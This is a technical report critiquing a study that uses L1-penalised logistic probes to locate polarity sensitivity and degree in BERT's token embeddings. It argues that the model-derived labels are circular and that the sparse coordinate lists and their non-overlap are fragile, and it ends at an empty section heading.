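# Sparse probes for polarity and degree in BERT token embeddings, and what non-overlapping coordinates can show

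## The claim that polarity and degree sit in different coordinates

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from the internal vectors of a larger model, which stays fixed during training. If the probe can predict from a word's vector alone whether the word is a noun or a verb, the vector contains information about part of speech. With a suitable penalty on its coefficients, a probe uses only a few of the numbers in the vector, and researchers often assume that those few are where the larger model encodes the property.

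In *Connecting degree and polarity*, Bylinina, Tikhonov and Garmash (2023) applied this method to English degree modifiers, words such as *slightly*, *very* and *extremely* that mark the degree to which an adjective applies. They probed for degree (low, medium or high) and for polarity sensitivity, which is a word's preference for affirmative or negative sentences. In the vectors that the language model BERT stores for these words, their probes selected 20 positions for polarity and 13 for degree, with none in common. Their main experiment teaches BERT new degree modifiers. The probe is a side analysis, but they use it to make a separate claim about how BERT encodes the two properties.

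### Token embeddings and contextual representations

Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google presented the model in *BERT* (2018). BERT is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position in a text from the vectors at all positions. The version discussed here, bert-base-uncased, is the smaller of the two sizes they reported on and ignores capitalization. It has 12 layers, 110 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers.

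BERT works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. It stores a vector of 768 numbers for each token, called the token embedding. Training sets these numbers and they don't change afterwards, so *very* has the same token embedding in every sentence. A coordinate is one of the 768 positions in the vector.

BERT looks up the embedding of each token in a sentence and adds two vectors to it, one for the token's position and one for which of two input segments the token belongs to. The sum goes into the first layer. Each layer outputs a contextual representation of the token, also 768 numbers long, which depends on the rest of the sentence. The word *very* has the same token embedding in "Lewis is very clever" and "Lewis isn't very clever", but different contextual representations.

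Devlin and colleagues trained BERT mainly by picking 15 per cent of the tokens at random, replacing most of them with a mask symbol, and having the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. Nobody labelled any word for degree or polarity, but a word that seldom follows *not* is a poor guess for a gap after *not*, and the model predicts better if its vectors carry that information somewhere. So it is reasonable to look for polarity in the token embeddings, though the later layers could also compute it from context.

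BERT has one token embedding for each vocabulary item, even if the item has several meanings. *Pretty* therefore has the same embedding in "a pretty garden" and "a pretty large house". A phrase such as *all that*, as in "not all that clever", has no token embedding of its own, because BERT stores separate vectors for *all* and *that*. Both facts matter for degree modifiers, since many of them have other uses or consist of several words.

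### Probes

Belinkov (2021) defines probing formally in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. An original model *f* maps an input *x* to an output and produces an intermediate representation *f_l(x)* at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f_l(x)* to a property *z*, such as a part-of-speech tag. The researcher trains *g* on a separate set of labelled examples and measures how well it predicts *z*. The resulting accuracy depends on the type of probe and the examples as well as on *f*, so it can change even when *f* stays the same.

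Probing is about a decade old. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on static word embeddings. Like BERT's token embeddings, these do not vary with the sentence. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation network, and Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* proposed the "linear classifier probe" and found that classes were easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. The name "diagnostic classifier" comes from work in Amsterdam by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, whose *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017) extended their workshop paper of the previous year. They trained small recurrent networks to solve nested sums such as ten minus (five plus three),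 and described two procedures a network might follow. One stores the result of each bracket until it is needed, and the other keeps a running total. Each procedure requires different quantities in memory at each step. They then trained classifiers to predict those quantities from the networks' hidden states, and the results fit the running total better.

Hupkes and colleagues used their classifiers to choose between two hypotheses about a computation, each with its own predictions. The search for polarity and degree coordinates instead takes the fitted classifier's coefficients to show where the model encodes each property.

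### Polarity sensitivity and degree modifiers

English speakers accept "Sally didn't like the marzipan at all" but reject "Sally liked the marzipan at all" (Israel 1996, *Polarity Sensitivity as Lexical Semantics*). Linguists call *at all* a negative polarity item. It also fits after *few* and *only*, in questions and in *if*-clauses. *Sorta* is a positive polarity item. "Maggie was sorta rude to her secretary" is fine, but the same sentence with *wasn't* is odd. Israel remarks that speakers are usually less sure about positive items than about negative ones, and a speaker who is contradicting someone may well use a positive item with negation.

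Degree modifiers with nearly the same meaning can differ in this respect. The judgements below are Israel's.

| Modifier | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| *a tad* | "Harry is a tad overweight": accepted | rejected |
| *the least bit* | "Harry is the least bit overweight": rejected | accepted |
| *a bit* | "Harry is a bit overweight": accepted | accepted |
| *awfully* | "Lewis is awfully clever": accepted | rejected |
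| *all that* | "Lewis is all that clever": rejected | accepted |
| *very* | "Lewis is very clever": accepted | accepted |

Israel explains the pattern with two features of word meaning. Quantitative value is whether a word sits high or low on a scale, and informative value is whether it conventionally makes a strong claim or an understated one. Negation reverses the scale. Saying that someone slept a lot is a strong claim and denying it is a weak one, but denying that she slept even a wink is a strong claim. An emphatic word for a tiny amount therefore needs a negative sentence, and an emphatic word for a huge amount needs an affirmative one. Understating words follow the opposite pattern, with small amounts in affirmative sentences (*a little bit*, *rather*) and fairly large ones in negative sentences (*much*, *all that*). Words such as *very* and *a bit* have a quantitative value but no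 fixed informative value, so they occur in both kinds of sentence.

Israel adds that the emphatic items tend to lie near the ends of the scale and the understating ones near the middle. The preferred polarity therefore alternates as degree increases, from negative (*at all*) to positive (*sorta*) to negative (*all that*) to positive (*totally*).

Solt and Wilson, in *M-modifiers, attenuation and polarity sensitivity* (2021), studied six modifiers from part of this scale: *fairly*, *pretty*, *somewhat*, *rather*, *kind of* and *sort of*. All six are positive polarity items, so "The issue is fairly important" is normal but "The issue isn't fairly important" is not. Solt and Wilson explain this by competition with the plain adjective. "The house is fairly large" suggests that the house is not very large, which "The house is large" does not. Under negation that suggestion disappears, so "not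 fairly large" is no more informative than "not large", and speakers use the shorter form. Solt, in *On saying less with more*, reports more generally that modifiers that weaken a statement tend to be polarity items, some positive (*pretty large*) and some negative (*isn't exactly hot*), though not necessarily in all their uses. For example, *quite* has a single token embedding in BERT, but according to Solt and Wilson it resists negation with *important* and allows it with *full*, as in "The cup isn't quite full".

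Bylinina and colleagues took from this literature a three-part pattern in which low-degree modifiers prefer affirmative sentences, middle-degree modifiers lean towards negative ones, and very high-degree modifiers prefer affirmative ones again. Authors name the classes differently. The words that Solt and Wilson call moderate-degree count as low in the BERT study, and *all that*, which Solt and Wilson call high-degree, would fall in the BERT study's middle range. The three-part pattern does not include Israel's lowest class, which contains *at all* and *the least bit*.

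Polarity and degree are therefore related but distinct. *Very* and *awfully* both express a high degree, but only *awfully* avoids negation, so degree alone doesn't determine polarity. Across many words, though, one partly predicts the other, so a classifier trained on polarity labels may also learn some information about degree.

### The result and its two wordings

The probe in the study was a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 768 coordinates of a token embedding by a coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability for each class. An L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The coordinates with nonzero coefficients form the probe's support.

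Bylinina and colleagues first scored a list of modifiers for polarity and degree, using BERT's own predictions, and then fitted one probe for each property in five folds of cross-validation, leaving out a different fifth of the words each time. They counted a coordinate only if its coefficient was non-zero in at least four of the five folds. The figures stand in the revised text of their preprint, *Connecting degree and polarity* (2021):

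| Property | Accuracy on training words | Accuracy on test words | Coordinates found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity | 79.2% | 74.7% | 20 |
| Degree | 73% | 72.3% | 13 |
| Both | | | 0 |

The accuracy gap between training and test words is small, 4.5 percentage points for polarity and less than one for degree, so the probes had not simply memorised their training words. But they were wrong about a quarter of the time or more. Their supports together make up only 33 of the 768 coordinates, a little over 4 per cent.

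The paper's account of the empty intersection changed between versions. The September 2021 preprint states that the analysis did not reveal any overlap between the two properties, while the October 2023 revision describes the result as "indicating no representational overlap". The earlier wording reports the outcome of a search, and it would remain true if BERT did use shared coordinates and the search had missed them. The later wording is a claim about BERT, and it follows from the search result only if the procedure would have found a shared coordinate had there been one. The probes' accuracies do not establish that, because a probe can classify three words in four correctly while leaving out many coordinates that carry the same information.

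If polarity and degree go together in usage, a model trained on usage might be expected to encode them in some of the same coordinates. This makes the stronger reading, that BERT separates the two, more interesting but also harder to accept. Finding twenty coordinates for one property and thirteen others for the other could reflect such a separation. It could equally mean that many coordinates are useful for each property, and that each probe selected a few that happened not to overlap with the other's.

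"No representational overlap" combines several claims, and any of them may hold while another fails.

An accuracy of 74.7 per cent is little evidence that the property is decodable until we know what a probe would score by always guessing the most common class, or by learning randomly assigned labels. Belinkov recommends controls of this kind for probing results in general. Another concern is that the labels in this study come from the same model whose vectors the probe examines.

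Even if the property is decodable, the selected coordinates may not be the right ones. The list depends on the paper's choice to require four folds out of five and on the strength of the penalty, and changing either would make it shorter or longer. Any two of the five folds also share most of their training words, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent samples would be.

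Even if each list of coordinates is sound, the lack of overlap may not show that BERT encodes polarity and degree separately. Two small sets drawn from 768 coordinates can easily have none in common by chance. BERT may also encode a property in a direction spread over many coordinates, in which case the coordinates in a list may be no more important than the ones left out.

Finally, a probe's high accuracy shows that the information is in the vector and that a classifier can extract it, but not that BERT uses these coordinates when it predicts a word. Belinkov regards the separation between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing, because the researcher trains the probe afterwards, on a different task, without involving the original model. To find out whether BERT relies on the information, someone has to change the vector and see whether the predictions change.

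## Scoring words for polarity and degree

Bylinina and colleagues trained their probes on labels derived from BERT itself. In *Connecting degree and polarity*, they used the probabilities BERT assigns in different contexts to give every word two scores between 0 and 1, then divided the words into two classes on each score.

### The polarity score and the word list

The polarity scores come from comparing affirmative and negative sentences in a generated set of 10,000 of the form "The reason is simple". With a mask before the adjective, as in "The reason is ___ simple", BERT assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A word's polarity score is the share of pairs in which BERT gives it a higher probability in the affirmative sentence than in the negative one. *Slightly* scores 0.99, *incredibly* 0.94 and *particularly* 0.1. *Slightly* and *incredibly* are far apart on the degree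 scale, but BERT favors both in affirmative sentences, as one would expect from Israel's account. *Particularly* sounds natural in understatements such as "not particularly simple".

The score measures how often a word is more probable in the affirmative sentence, not by how much. A word scores 1.0 if it is more probable there in every pair, whether by 1 per cent or by a factor of fifty. So the 0.99 for *slightly* means that it is consistently more probable in the affirmative sentence, but not necessarily by much. The sentences also test only plain negation, so the score could miss how a word behaves in questions and *if*-clauses.

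Bylinina and colleagues started with 415 tokens and cut the list by hand to 98, so the result depends on their judgement of what counts as a degree modifier. The list also includes only words with their own token embedding, which excludes much of the vocabulary linguists used to build their theories of polarity. Only two of the six modifiers in Israel's table, *awfully* and *very*, are single words, and two of Solt and Wilson's six, *kind of* and *sort of*, are excluded because they are phrases.

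### The degree score and its check

Negation gives a direct test of polarity, but degree has no equally simple pair of test sentences. Bylinina and colleagues instead used answer particles, the short words that open a reply. They chose ten that go with low degree and ten that go with high degree, then scored each modifier by how BERT's predictions associate it with the two groups. A higher score means a higher degree.

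They checked the score on ten modifiers whose degree is not in dispute. The low-degree words averaged 0.22 and the high-degree words 0.56. This difference is in the right direction, and 0.34 is a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. But the averages don't show whether the two groups overlap, and ten clear cases are little evidence of how well the score works for the many modifiers in between. *Very*, which any speaker would call a high-degree word, scores 0.45.

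For the probe, Bylinina and colleagues split the polarity scores at 0.5 and the degree scores at 0.4. The degree cut-off is close to 0.39, the midpoint between the two averages, and it puts *very* in the high class. A cut-off of 0.5 would put *very* in the low class with *slightly*. If the ten undisputed words helped to set the cut-off, they aren't an independent test of it.

Two degree classes also cannot capture the three-part pattern, because a single cut groups the middle words with either the low or the high words. The high class may then contain both words that avoid negation and words that favour it. This weakens the relation between the polarity and degree labels and makes the two probes more likely to pick different coordinates.

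### BERT's output layer reuses the token embeddings

BERT's predictions come from its prediction head, the block that turns *x*, the last layer's vector at the masked position, into probabilities. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) write out its steps in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*. The head multiplies *x* by a matrix, adds a bias and applies GELU, a smooth nonlinear function. It then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned bias vector. The result, *t*, has 768 coordinates and depends only on the sentence around the mask.

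The head then uses *t* to score every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies *t* and the token's vector coordinate by coordinate, sums the products and adds a number specific to that token. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, giving probabilities that add up to one.

The vectors in this last step are the token embeddings. According to a code comment quoted in *Understanding BertLMPredictionHead*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, the output weights are the same as the input embeddings, with an extra output bias for each token. *SenseBERT* (2019) describes the original BERT the same way, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the shared matrix as the default.

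Researchers call this weight tying. Press and Wolf (2016) recommended it in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* after finding that it improved the predictions of several language models and could shrink translation models to less than half their size without hurting their performance.

BERT is a tied model, so it uses the same 768 numbers to represent a word it reads and a word it might predict. To find out which role shapes these numbers more, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of the language model OLMo-1B. The untied version has separate input and output matrices. After the best linear mapping between the spaces, the tied embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 to the untied output vectors and 0.525 to the untied input vectors. When they trained a tied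 model from scratch, about 70 per cent of the training signal to the shared matrix in the first thousand steps came from the output side.

Lopardo and colleagues list BERT among the tied models but did not test it, and they caution that their findings may not extend to models that do not predict text from left to right. In BERT's training, every position uses an input embedding but only the masked positions produce an output signal, which could affect the balance between the shared matrix's input and output roles. That balance is an open question in BERT, but the derivation below does not depend on it because it requires only that the matrix is shared.

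### Why a linear probe should succeed on these labels

The derivation that follows is the reference's own. Take a modifier *m* with token embedding *e* and output bias *b*. In a context with transformed vector *t*, BERT's log probability for *m* is

log p(m) = t · e + b − log Z

where *t · e* is the sum of coordinate-by-coordinate products and *Z* is the softmax normaliser, the sum of the exponentiated totals over the whole vocabulary. Now subtract the value in the negative sentence from the value in the affirmative one. The bias *b* belongs to the word and is the same in both, so it cancels:

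log p_pos(m) − log p_neg(m) = (t_pos − t_neg) · e − (log Z_pos − log Z_neg)

The word does better in the affirmative sentence exactly when this difference is above zero, which means

(t_pos − t_neg) · e > log Z_pos − log Z_neg

Neither *t_pos − t_neg* nor the right-hand side depends on which modifier is being scored. Each pair of sentences therefore gives a fixed direction, *d* = *t_pos − t_neg*, and a fixed threshold, *c*, equal to the right-hand side. Together they define a linear classifier that tests whether the token embedding goes far enough in direction *d* to pass *c*. The polarity score is the share of these classifiers that label the modifier "affirmative".

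Here is an example with invented numbers, with two coordinates in place of 768 and three pairs of sentences in place of thousands.

| Pair | *d* | *c* | Word A, *e* = (2, 1) | Word B, *e* = (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 > 0.5: affirmative | −1 < 0.5: negative |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 3 > 1.5: affirmative | 1 < 1.5: negative |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 1 < 1.2: negative | 2 > 1.2: affirmative |
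| Score | | | 0.67 | 0.33 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, word A gets the label "affirmative" and word B the label "negative". A single linear rule with the average direction, (0.67, 0.67), and the average threshold, 1.07, gives the same labels. Word A scores 2 along that direction, which is above the threshold, and word B scores 0.67, which is below it.

A vote among many linear rules is not always equivalent to a single linear rule. A word scores above 0.5 when the median of *d · e − c* over all pairs is positive, while the average rule requires a positive mean. The two agree whenever the values are spread symmetrically around their mean, but can disagree if a word's values are far above zero for a few pairs and slightly below zero for the rest. With a cut-off of 0.4 and normally distributed values, a word passes when their mean is above about minus a quarter of their standard deviation. This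 is also a linear rule if the standard deviation is similar for all words.

The same algebra applies to any score that compares the probability of one masked word in two contexts. For degree, the contexts are replies that open with a high or a low particle. A researcher could also mask the particle and measure how a visible modifier changes the particle's probability. The modifier's embedding would then pass through all twelve of BERT's layers, so its relation to the score might not be linear.

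Replacing the share of pairs won with BERT's average log-probability difference would make the circularity complete. That average equals the mean *d* multiplied by *e*, minus the mean *c*, so it is exactly linear in the embedding for every token, including *Tuesday* and the comma. Ordinary regression over the 30,000 tokens would recover the mean *d* without error. This would hold even for a BERT with random weights, provided that its input and output matrices were tied, because the derivation depends only on the architecture.

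The researchers calculated these labels from the same embeddings that the linear probe uses, so when the probe predicts the labels for three words in four, it is mostly recovering their calculation. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that training put polarity into the embeddings. A good control would be to score the 98 words with an untrained BERT, fit the probe to its embeddings and see how much of the accuracy remains.

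The derivation doesn't explain why a probe should succeed with only 20 coordinates, because *t_pos − t_neg* can have non-zero values in all 768. But anyone with the sentences can use it to look for polarity without a probe, by averaging *t_pos − t_neg* over the pairs and checking whether the coordinates with the largest contributions are the ones the probe selected. The same average for degree would give a second direction, and the angle between the two directions would measure how far BERT's own readout separates polarity from degree.

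An earlier experiment found a related alignment that was not built in. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) examines downward-monotone contexts, which allow an inference from a general term to a more specific one. For example, "Nobody ate fruit" implies "Nobody ate apples". Negative polarity items typically occur in such contexts. The researchers trained a diagnostic classifier to distinguish downward-monotone contexts from upward-monotone ones, where the inference runs the other way. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by the similarity between its output vector and the classifier's coefficients. The negative polarity items had a median rank of 9. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) presents the same experiment and reports that there were eleven of these items.

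The labels in that experiment came from the type of context, not the model's word predictions, so the classifier could have found a direction unrelated to the negative polarity items. The close match is therefore a finding about the language models. A comparable finding about BERT's degree modifiers would require labels that do not come from BERT's output layer.

### Choosing other labels

BERT's own scores are well suited to locating a preference that BERT shows in its predictions, since human labels would misrepresent that preference wherever BERT and English speakers disagree. But they are a poor choice for finding out whether the embeddings contain what speakers know about *slightly* and *particularly*. Readers could easily take the claim that BERT represents polarity and degree separately to mean that the embeddings contain this knowledge.

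Using human judgements would remove the circularity entirely. Speakers could rate each modifier in affirmative and negated sentences, and place it on a degree scale in a separate task. Words such as *quite* vary with the adjective, so each modifier would have to be rated with several adjectives. Speakers are also less sure about positive polarity items, so the results would have to include how far the raters agree.

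Corpus counts take less work to collect. For each modifier, one would count how often it follows *is* and how often it follows *isn't* or *is not*, then compare the ratio with that of adjectives without a modifier. This baseline is needed because affirmative sentences are far more common than negated ones. Rare modifiers will have too few negated examples for a reliable ratio. Because BERT also learned from text, its predictions should largely agree with the corpus labels, but that agreement would come from its training, not its architecture.

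One could also use a model with separate input and output matrices. Lopardo and colleagues report that many large models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, now have them, and that the Qwen3 family ties the two matrices only in its smaller versions. In an untied model the derivation applies to the output vectors, so probing the input embeddings is a fairer test. The test is still not fully independent, because the input and output vectors of the untied OLMo-1B had a cosine similarity of 0.574 after linear mapping. These models also process text from left to right, so they predict the modifier without access to the adjective, and the researcher would have to compare the probabilities of whole sentences.

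### Cut-offs, class sizes and word frequency

Reducing a score to one of two classes discards most of its information. Words at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same polarity label, while words at 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite ones. With 10,000 independent pairs, chance variation in a score near 0.5 would be about 0.005, but the sentences share one template, so the uncertainty is larger. Degree scores are even more fragile because they are based on twenty particles. Recomputing them with one particle left out each time would show whether *very* stays above 0.4.

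A repeat of the study could avoid the cut-offs by fitting a penalised linear regression directly to the scores. If it needs class labels, it could leave out the words nearest the boundary, or move the cut-off by 0.05 in each direction and report which coordinates remain selected.

A polarity score of 0.5 is also not neutral, because of the normaliser. In "The reason is ___ simple", BERT can fill the gap with *not*, which is much less likely if the sentence is already negative. Suppose *not* takes 30 per cent of the probability in the affirmative sentence and none in the negative one. A modifier with the same share of the remaining probability in both sentences is then only 0.7 times as likely in the affirmative sentence as in the negative one. It loses every such pair and scores 0, even though its share is the same in both. Rescaling the probabilities so that the 98 modifiers add up to one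 in each sentence would remove this effect. In the derivation, this rescaling changes the thresholds *c* but not the directions *d*.

The cut-offs also determine how many words fall into each class, but Bylinina and colleagues do not report those numbers. If 74 of the 98 words were affirmative, a classifier that always predicted "affirmative" would be right 75.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the polarity probe on its test words. For degree, 71 words in one class would be enough for such a classifier to match the probe. An imbalance of this size is plausible for polarity because both the low and the very high modifiers are supposed to occur more often in affirmative sentences. A table with the number of words in each combination of polarity and degree would show whether the classes are this unbalanced and how closely the two labels are associated in this list.

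Word frequency could also produce a misleading result, but the pairwise comparison removes part of its effect. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the bias vector in layer normalisation raises the probability of frequent words. When they removed it from the cased version of the smaller BERT model, the divergence between the model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.20 to 0.39. This vector is the same in every context, so it cancels in *t_pos − t_neg*, as does each token's own output bias. A modifier therefore does not get a high polarity score merely because BERT predicts it often in all contexts.

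Word frequency can still affect the scores through the length of the embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues found that, early in OLMo-1B's training, tied embeddings get longer as word frequency rises to about 10,000 occurrences, then get shorter. For a word with a very short embedding, *d · e* is close to zero in every pair, so its score depends almost entirely on how often the threshold *c* is negative, whatever the word means. If BERT's embeddings show a similar pattern, words of similar frequency could get similar scores for this reason alone.

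The probe can also pick up frequency directly. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2 model, another tied language model, the position of a word's embedding along that bias vector has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the word's frequency. If the high-degree modifiers in the list are on average more common than the low-degree ones, a probe could separate the two classes using frequency, and some of the 13 degree coordinates would then encode frequency. A classifier trained only on log word frequency would show how much of the accuracy this explains.

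## Fitting a sparse probe and checking that it has learned something

A polarity probe separates the affirmative words from the negative ones. With 98 words and 768 coordinates for each, countless rules would do this equally well, and the L1 penalty determines which one the probe uses. The list of 20 polarity coordinates therefore depends on the fitting method as well as on BERT.

### Why an L1 penalty produces exact zeros

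Let *x_ij* be coordinate *j* of the token embedding of word *i*, and let *t_i* be 1 if the word's label is "affirmative" and 0 if it is "negative". Logistic regression gives each coordinate a coefficient *w_j*, adds an intercept *b* and predicts the probability of "affirmative" as

p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ_j w_j x_ij + b)))

The best coefficients are those that minimise

−(1/n) Σ_i [t_i log p_i + (1 − t_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ Σ_j |w_j|

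where *n* is the number of training words. The first part is the loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The second part is the L1 penalty, and λ is its strength.

Take a coefficient that is currently zero. The slope of the loss with respect to it is

g_j = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − t_i) x_ij

The factor *p_i − t_i* is the probe's error on word *i*, so the slope is steep when coordinate *j* correlates strongly with the remaining errors. Moving *w_j* from zero to a small value δ lowers the loss by at most |g_j|δ and adds λδ to the penalty. If |g_j| is at most λ, the move cannot lower the total, so the coefficient stays at exactly zero.

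With a very large λ, all 768 coefficients are zero. As λ falls, the coordinate with the steepest slope enters the probe first. If the classes are equal in size, that slope is a quarter of the difference between the coordinate's averages in the two classes, so this is the coordinate whose class averages differ most. Its entry changes the errors and therefore the slopes of the other coordinates. A coordinate that separates the classes well on its own may still get a coefficient of zero because one already in the probe accounts for the same words.

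With an L2 penalty, λ Σ_j w_j², by contrast, moving a coefficient from zero by δ adds only λδ² to the penalty. For a small enough δ, this is less than the reduction in loss, which is about |g_j|δ, so any coordinate with a non-zero slope gets a non-zero coefficient. Suppose the loss for one coefficient is ½(w − 0.3)², which is lowest at 0.3 without a penalty. With λ at 0.4, L1 gives 0 and L2 gives 0.17. If the unpenalized best value were 1, L1 would give 0.60 and L2 would give 0.56. In this example, both penalties shrink the larger coefficient by a similar amount, but only L1 sets the smaller one to zero.

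An L1 probe gives a coordinate zero weight when its association with the remaining errors is too weak to justify the penalty, so a coordinate with zero weight may still carry information about polarity.

### Why the penalty must have been strong

In five-fold cross-validation on 98 words, each probe trains on 78 or 79 of them. A probe classifies all 78 correctly if its weighted sum plus intercept equals 1 for every affirmative word and −1 for every negative word. These conditions give 78 equations with 769 unknowns. Unless some of the embeddings are redundant, the equations have infinitely many solutions for any set of labels, so a probe could reach 100 per cent training accuracy even if the labels were random.

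The polarity probe in *Connecting degree and polarity* classified about 62 of its 78 training words correctly (79.2 per cent). An unpenalised probe would have classified them all correctly, so the penalty must have been strong enough to leave about 16 misclassified, unless the solver stopped long before reaching the minimum. Bylinina and colleagues do not report the strength of the penalty, the solver or whether they rescaled the coordinates.

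Even a very weak L1 penalty selects few coordinates in this setting. Except in degenerate cases, an L1 solution has no more non-zero coefficients than there are training words, so at least 690 of the 768 coefficients would be zero in a fold with 78 words. This is true however BERT encodes polarity, and even if the labels are assigned by coin toss. The small number of coordinates is therefore not in itself evidence that polarity occupies a small part of the embedding.

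### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Researchers usually choose λ by nested cross-validation. They set aside one outer fold of about 20 words for testing and divide the other 78 into inner folds. For each candidate λ, they fit a probe on all but one of the inner folds, measure its loss on the one left out, and repeat this until each inner fold has been left out once. They then refit the probe on all 78 words with the best λ, and only then score it on the 20 test words. If the test words were also used to choose λ, the probe's accuracy on them would overstate its accuracy on new words.

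Comparisons between values of λ are noisy on inner folds of about 16 words, so the five outer folds may have different values of λ and supports of different sizes. The count of 20 coordinates would be easier to interpret next to the counts for a range of penalties.

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, published a grid of this kind for classifiers that predict part of speech from a network's internal vectors. They trained on 20,000 sentences. Their English classifier scored 94.0 per cent without a penalty. An L1 strength of 0.00001 lowered that by about 0.6 percentage points, while 0.001 reduced it to 82.8 per cent and 0.01 to 47.7 per cent. They chose 0.00001 to keep the accuracy of the unpenalised classifier. That value can't simply be reused for 98 words, where an unpenalised probe fits its training labels perfectly and the penalty has to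 constrain the probe much more.

The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the coordinates. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.05, its coefficient has to be 20 times as large as that of a coordinate with a standard deviation of 1 to have the same effect on the prediction, and it incurs 20 times the penalty. Without rescaling, an L1 probe is therefore more likely to select coordinates that vary a lot. Researchers usually avoid this by standardising each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They should calculate both from the training words alone, so that no information about the test words enters the fit.

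In the Python library scikit-learn, the default setting corresponds to a λ of 1/78 for 78 training words. With equal classes, a standardised coordinate can be the first to enter the probe if its correlation with the label is above about 0.03, whereas a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.05 would need a correlation above 0.51. The same default therefore barely restricts a probe on standardised embeddings but severely restricts one on small raw values.

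Solvers also differ in whether they set coefficients to exactly zero. Coordinate descent and proximal methods do, but ordinary gradient descent leaves many coefficients only close to zero, so counting the support requires a threshold. Dalvi and colleagues used gradient descent and avoided choosing a threshold by ranking the coefficients by absolute value. Some solvers also penalise the intercept. If most of the words are affirmative, the penalised intercept may be too small, and a coordinate with nearly the same positive value for every word can enter the support to compensate. Standardising prevents this by giving every coordinate a mean of zero.

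### Two correlated coordinates

An L1 probe tends not to select two coordinates that carry the same information. The following example, with numbers invented for this report, uses half the mean squared error instead of the logistic loss to keep the arithmetic simple. Two standardised coordinates, A and B, have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Their correlations with the standardised label are 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B, and λ is 0.2.

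With only A in the probe, A's coefficient is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The size of the slope for B is then 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.195, which is below 0.2, so B's coefficient stays at zero. If a slightly different sample of words gave correlations of 0.48 for A and 0.50 for B, the probe would keep B and drop A.

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, combines both penalties as λ₁ Σ|w_j| + λ₂ Σw_j². The squared term is smaller when two coordinates share the same total weight. Two coefficients of 0.15 have squares that sum to 0.045, whereas a single coefficient of 0.30 has a square of 0.09. With λ₁ at 0.2 and λ₂ at 0.25, both coordinates stay in the probe.

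| Penalty | Correlations with the label (A, B) | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.30 | 0 |
| L1 | 0.48, 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Elastic net | 0.50, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Elastic net | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

In the first row, B would need a correlation above 0.485 with the label to enter alongside A. In samples of 79 words, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of about 0.03, larger than the 0.02 gap between A and B. Swapping a few words can therefore change which coordinate the probe selects, with hardly any change in its accuracy.

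The polarity and degree lists could have no coordinates in common even if coordinates A and B both carried information about both properties, because the polarity probe could keep A and the degree probe could keep B.

Few pairs of coordinates in BERT may be as closely correlated as this, but groups of coordinates can also replace one another. Over 78 words, a weighted sum of 78 coordinates can generally reproduce any other coordinate's values exactly. Replacing L1 with the elastic net makes the choice between closely correlated coordinates less arbitrary, but it selects more coordinates, and the number depends on a second penalty.

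### Baselines for the accuracy

Accuracy can be misleading without a majority-class baseline. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020), a probe for Latin grammatical attributes was right slightly more than 65 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common value was also right 65 per cent of the time.

They therefore relied more on mutual information, which measures how much the vectors reduce uncertainty about the label. It can be estimated from the probabilities the probe gives to the correct labels of test words. Dividing the estimate by the initial uncertainty puts it on a scale where 1 means no uncertainty remains. The estimate for Latin was roughly zero. The measure would also be useful for polarity, because a rule based only on class sizes would score zero, however unbalanced the classes.

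Dalvi and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, which gives every word the tag it most often had in the training data. It scored 91.6 per cent on English parts of speech, against 93.5 per cent for a classifier trained on the vectors of a translation model. In French, the classifiers fell below the baseline in two of four comparisons. A probe can therefore score above 90 per cent while learning little or nothing beyond each word's most common tag. This baseline cannot be used for the degree modifiers, because each word occurs only once and none of the test words appear in the probe's training data.

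A frequency-only classifier fitted in the same five folds can serve as a baseline. A researcher could also add log frequency to the embedding probe and exempt its coefficient from the penalty. The slope *g_j* would then depend on the errors that remain after accounting for frequency, and the coefficient of a coordinate that only tracks frequency would tend to stay at zero. If the list of 20 polarity coordinates shrank to a handful, most of the original 20 would have been selected because they track frequency.

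### Label permutation

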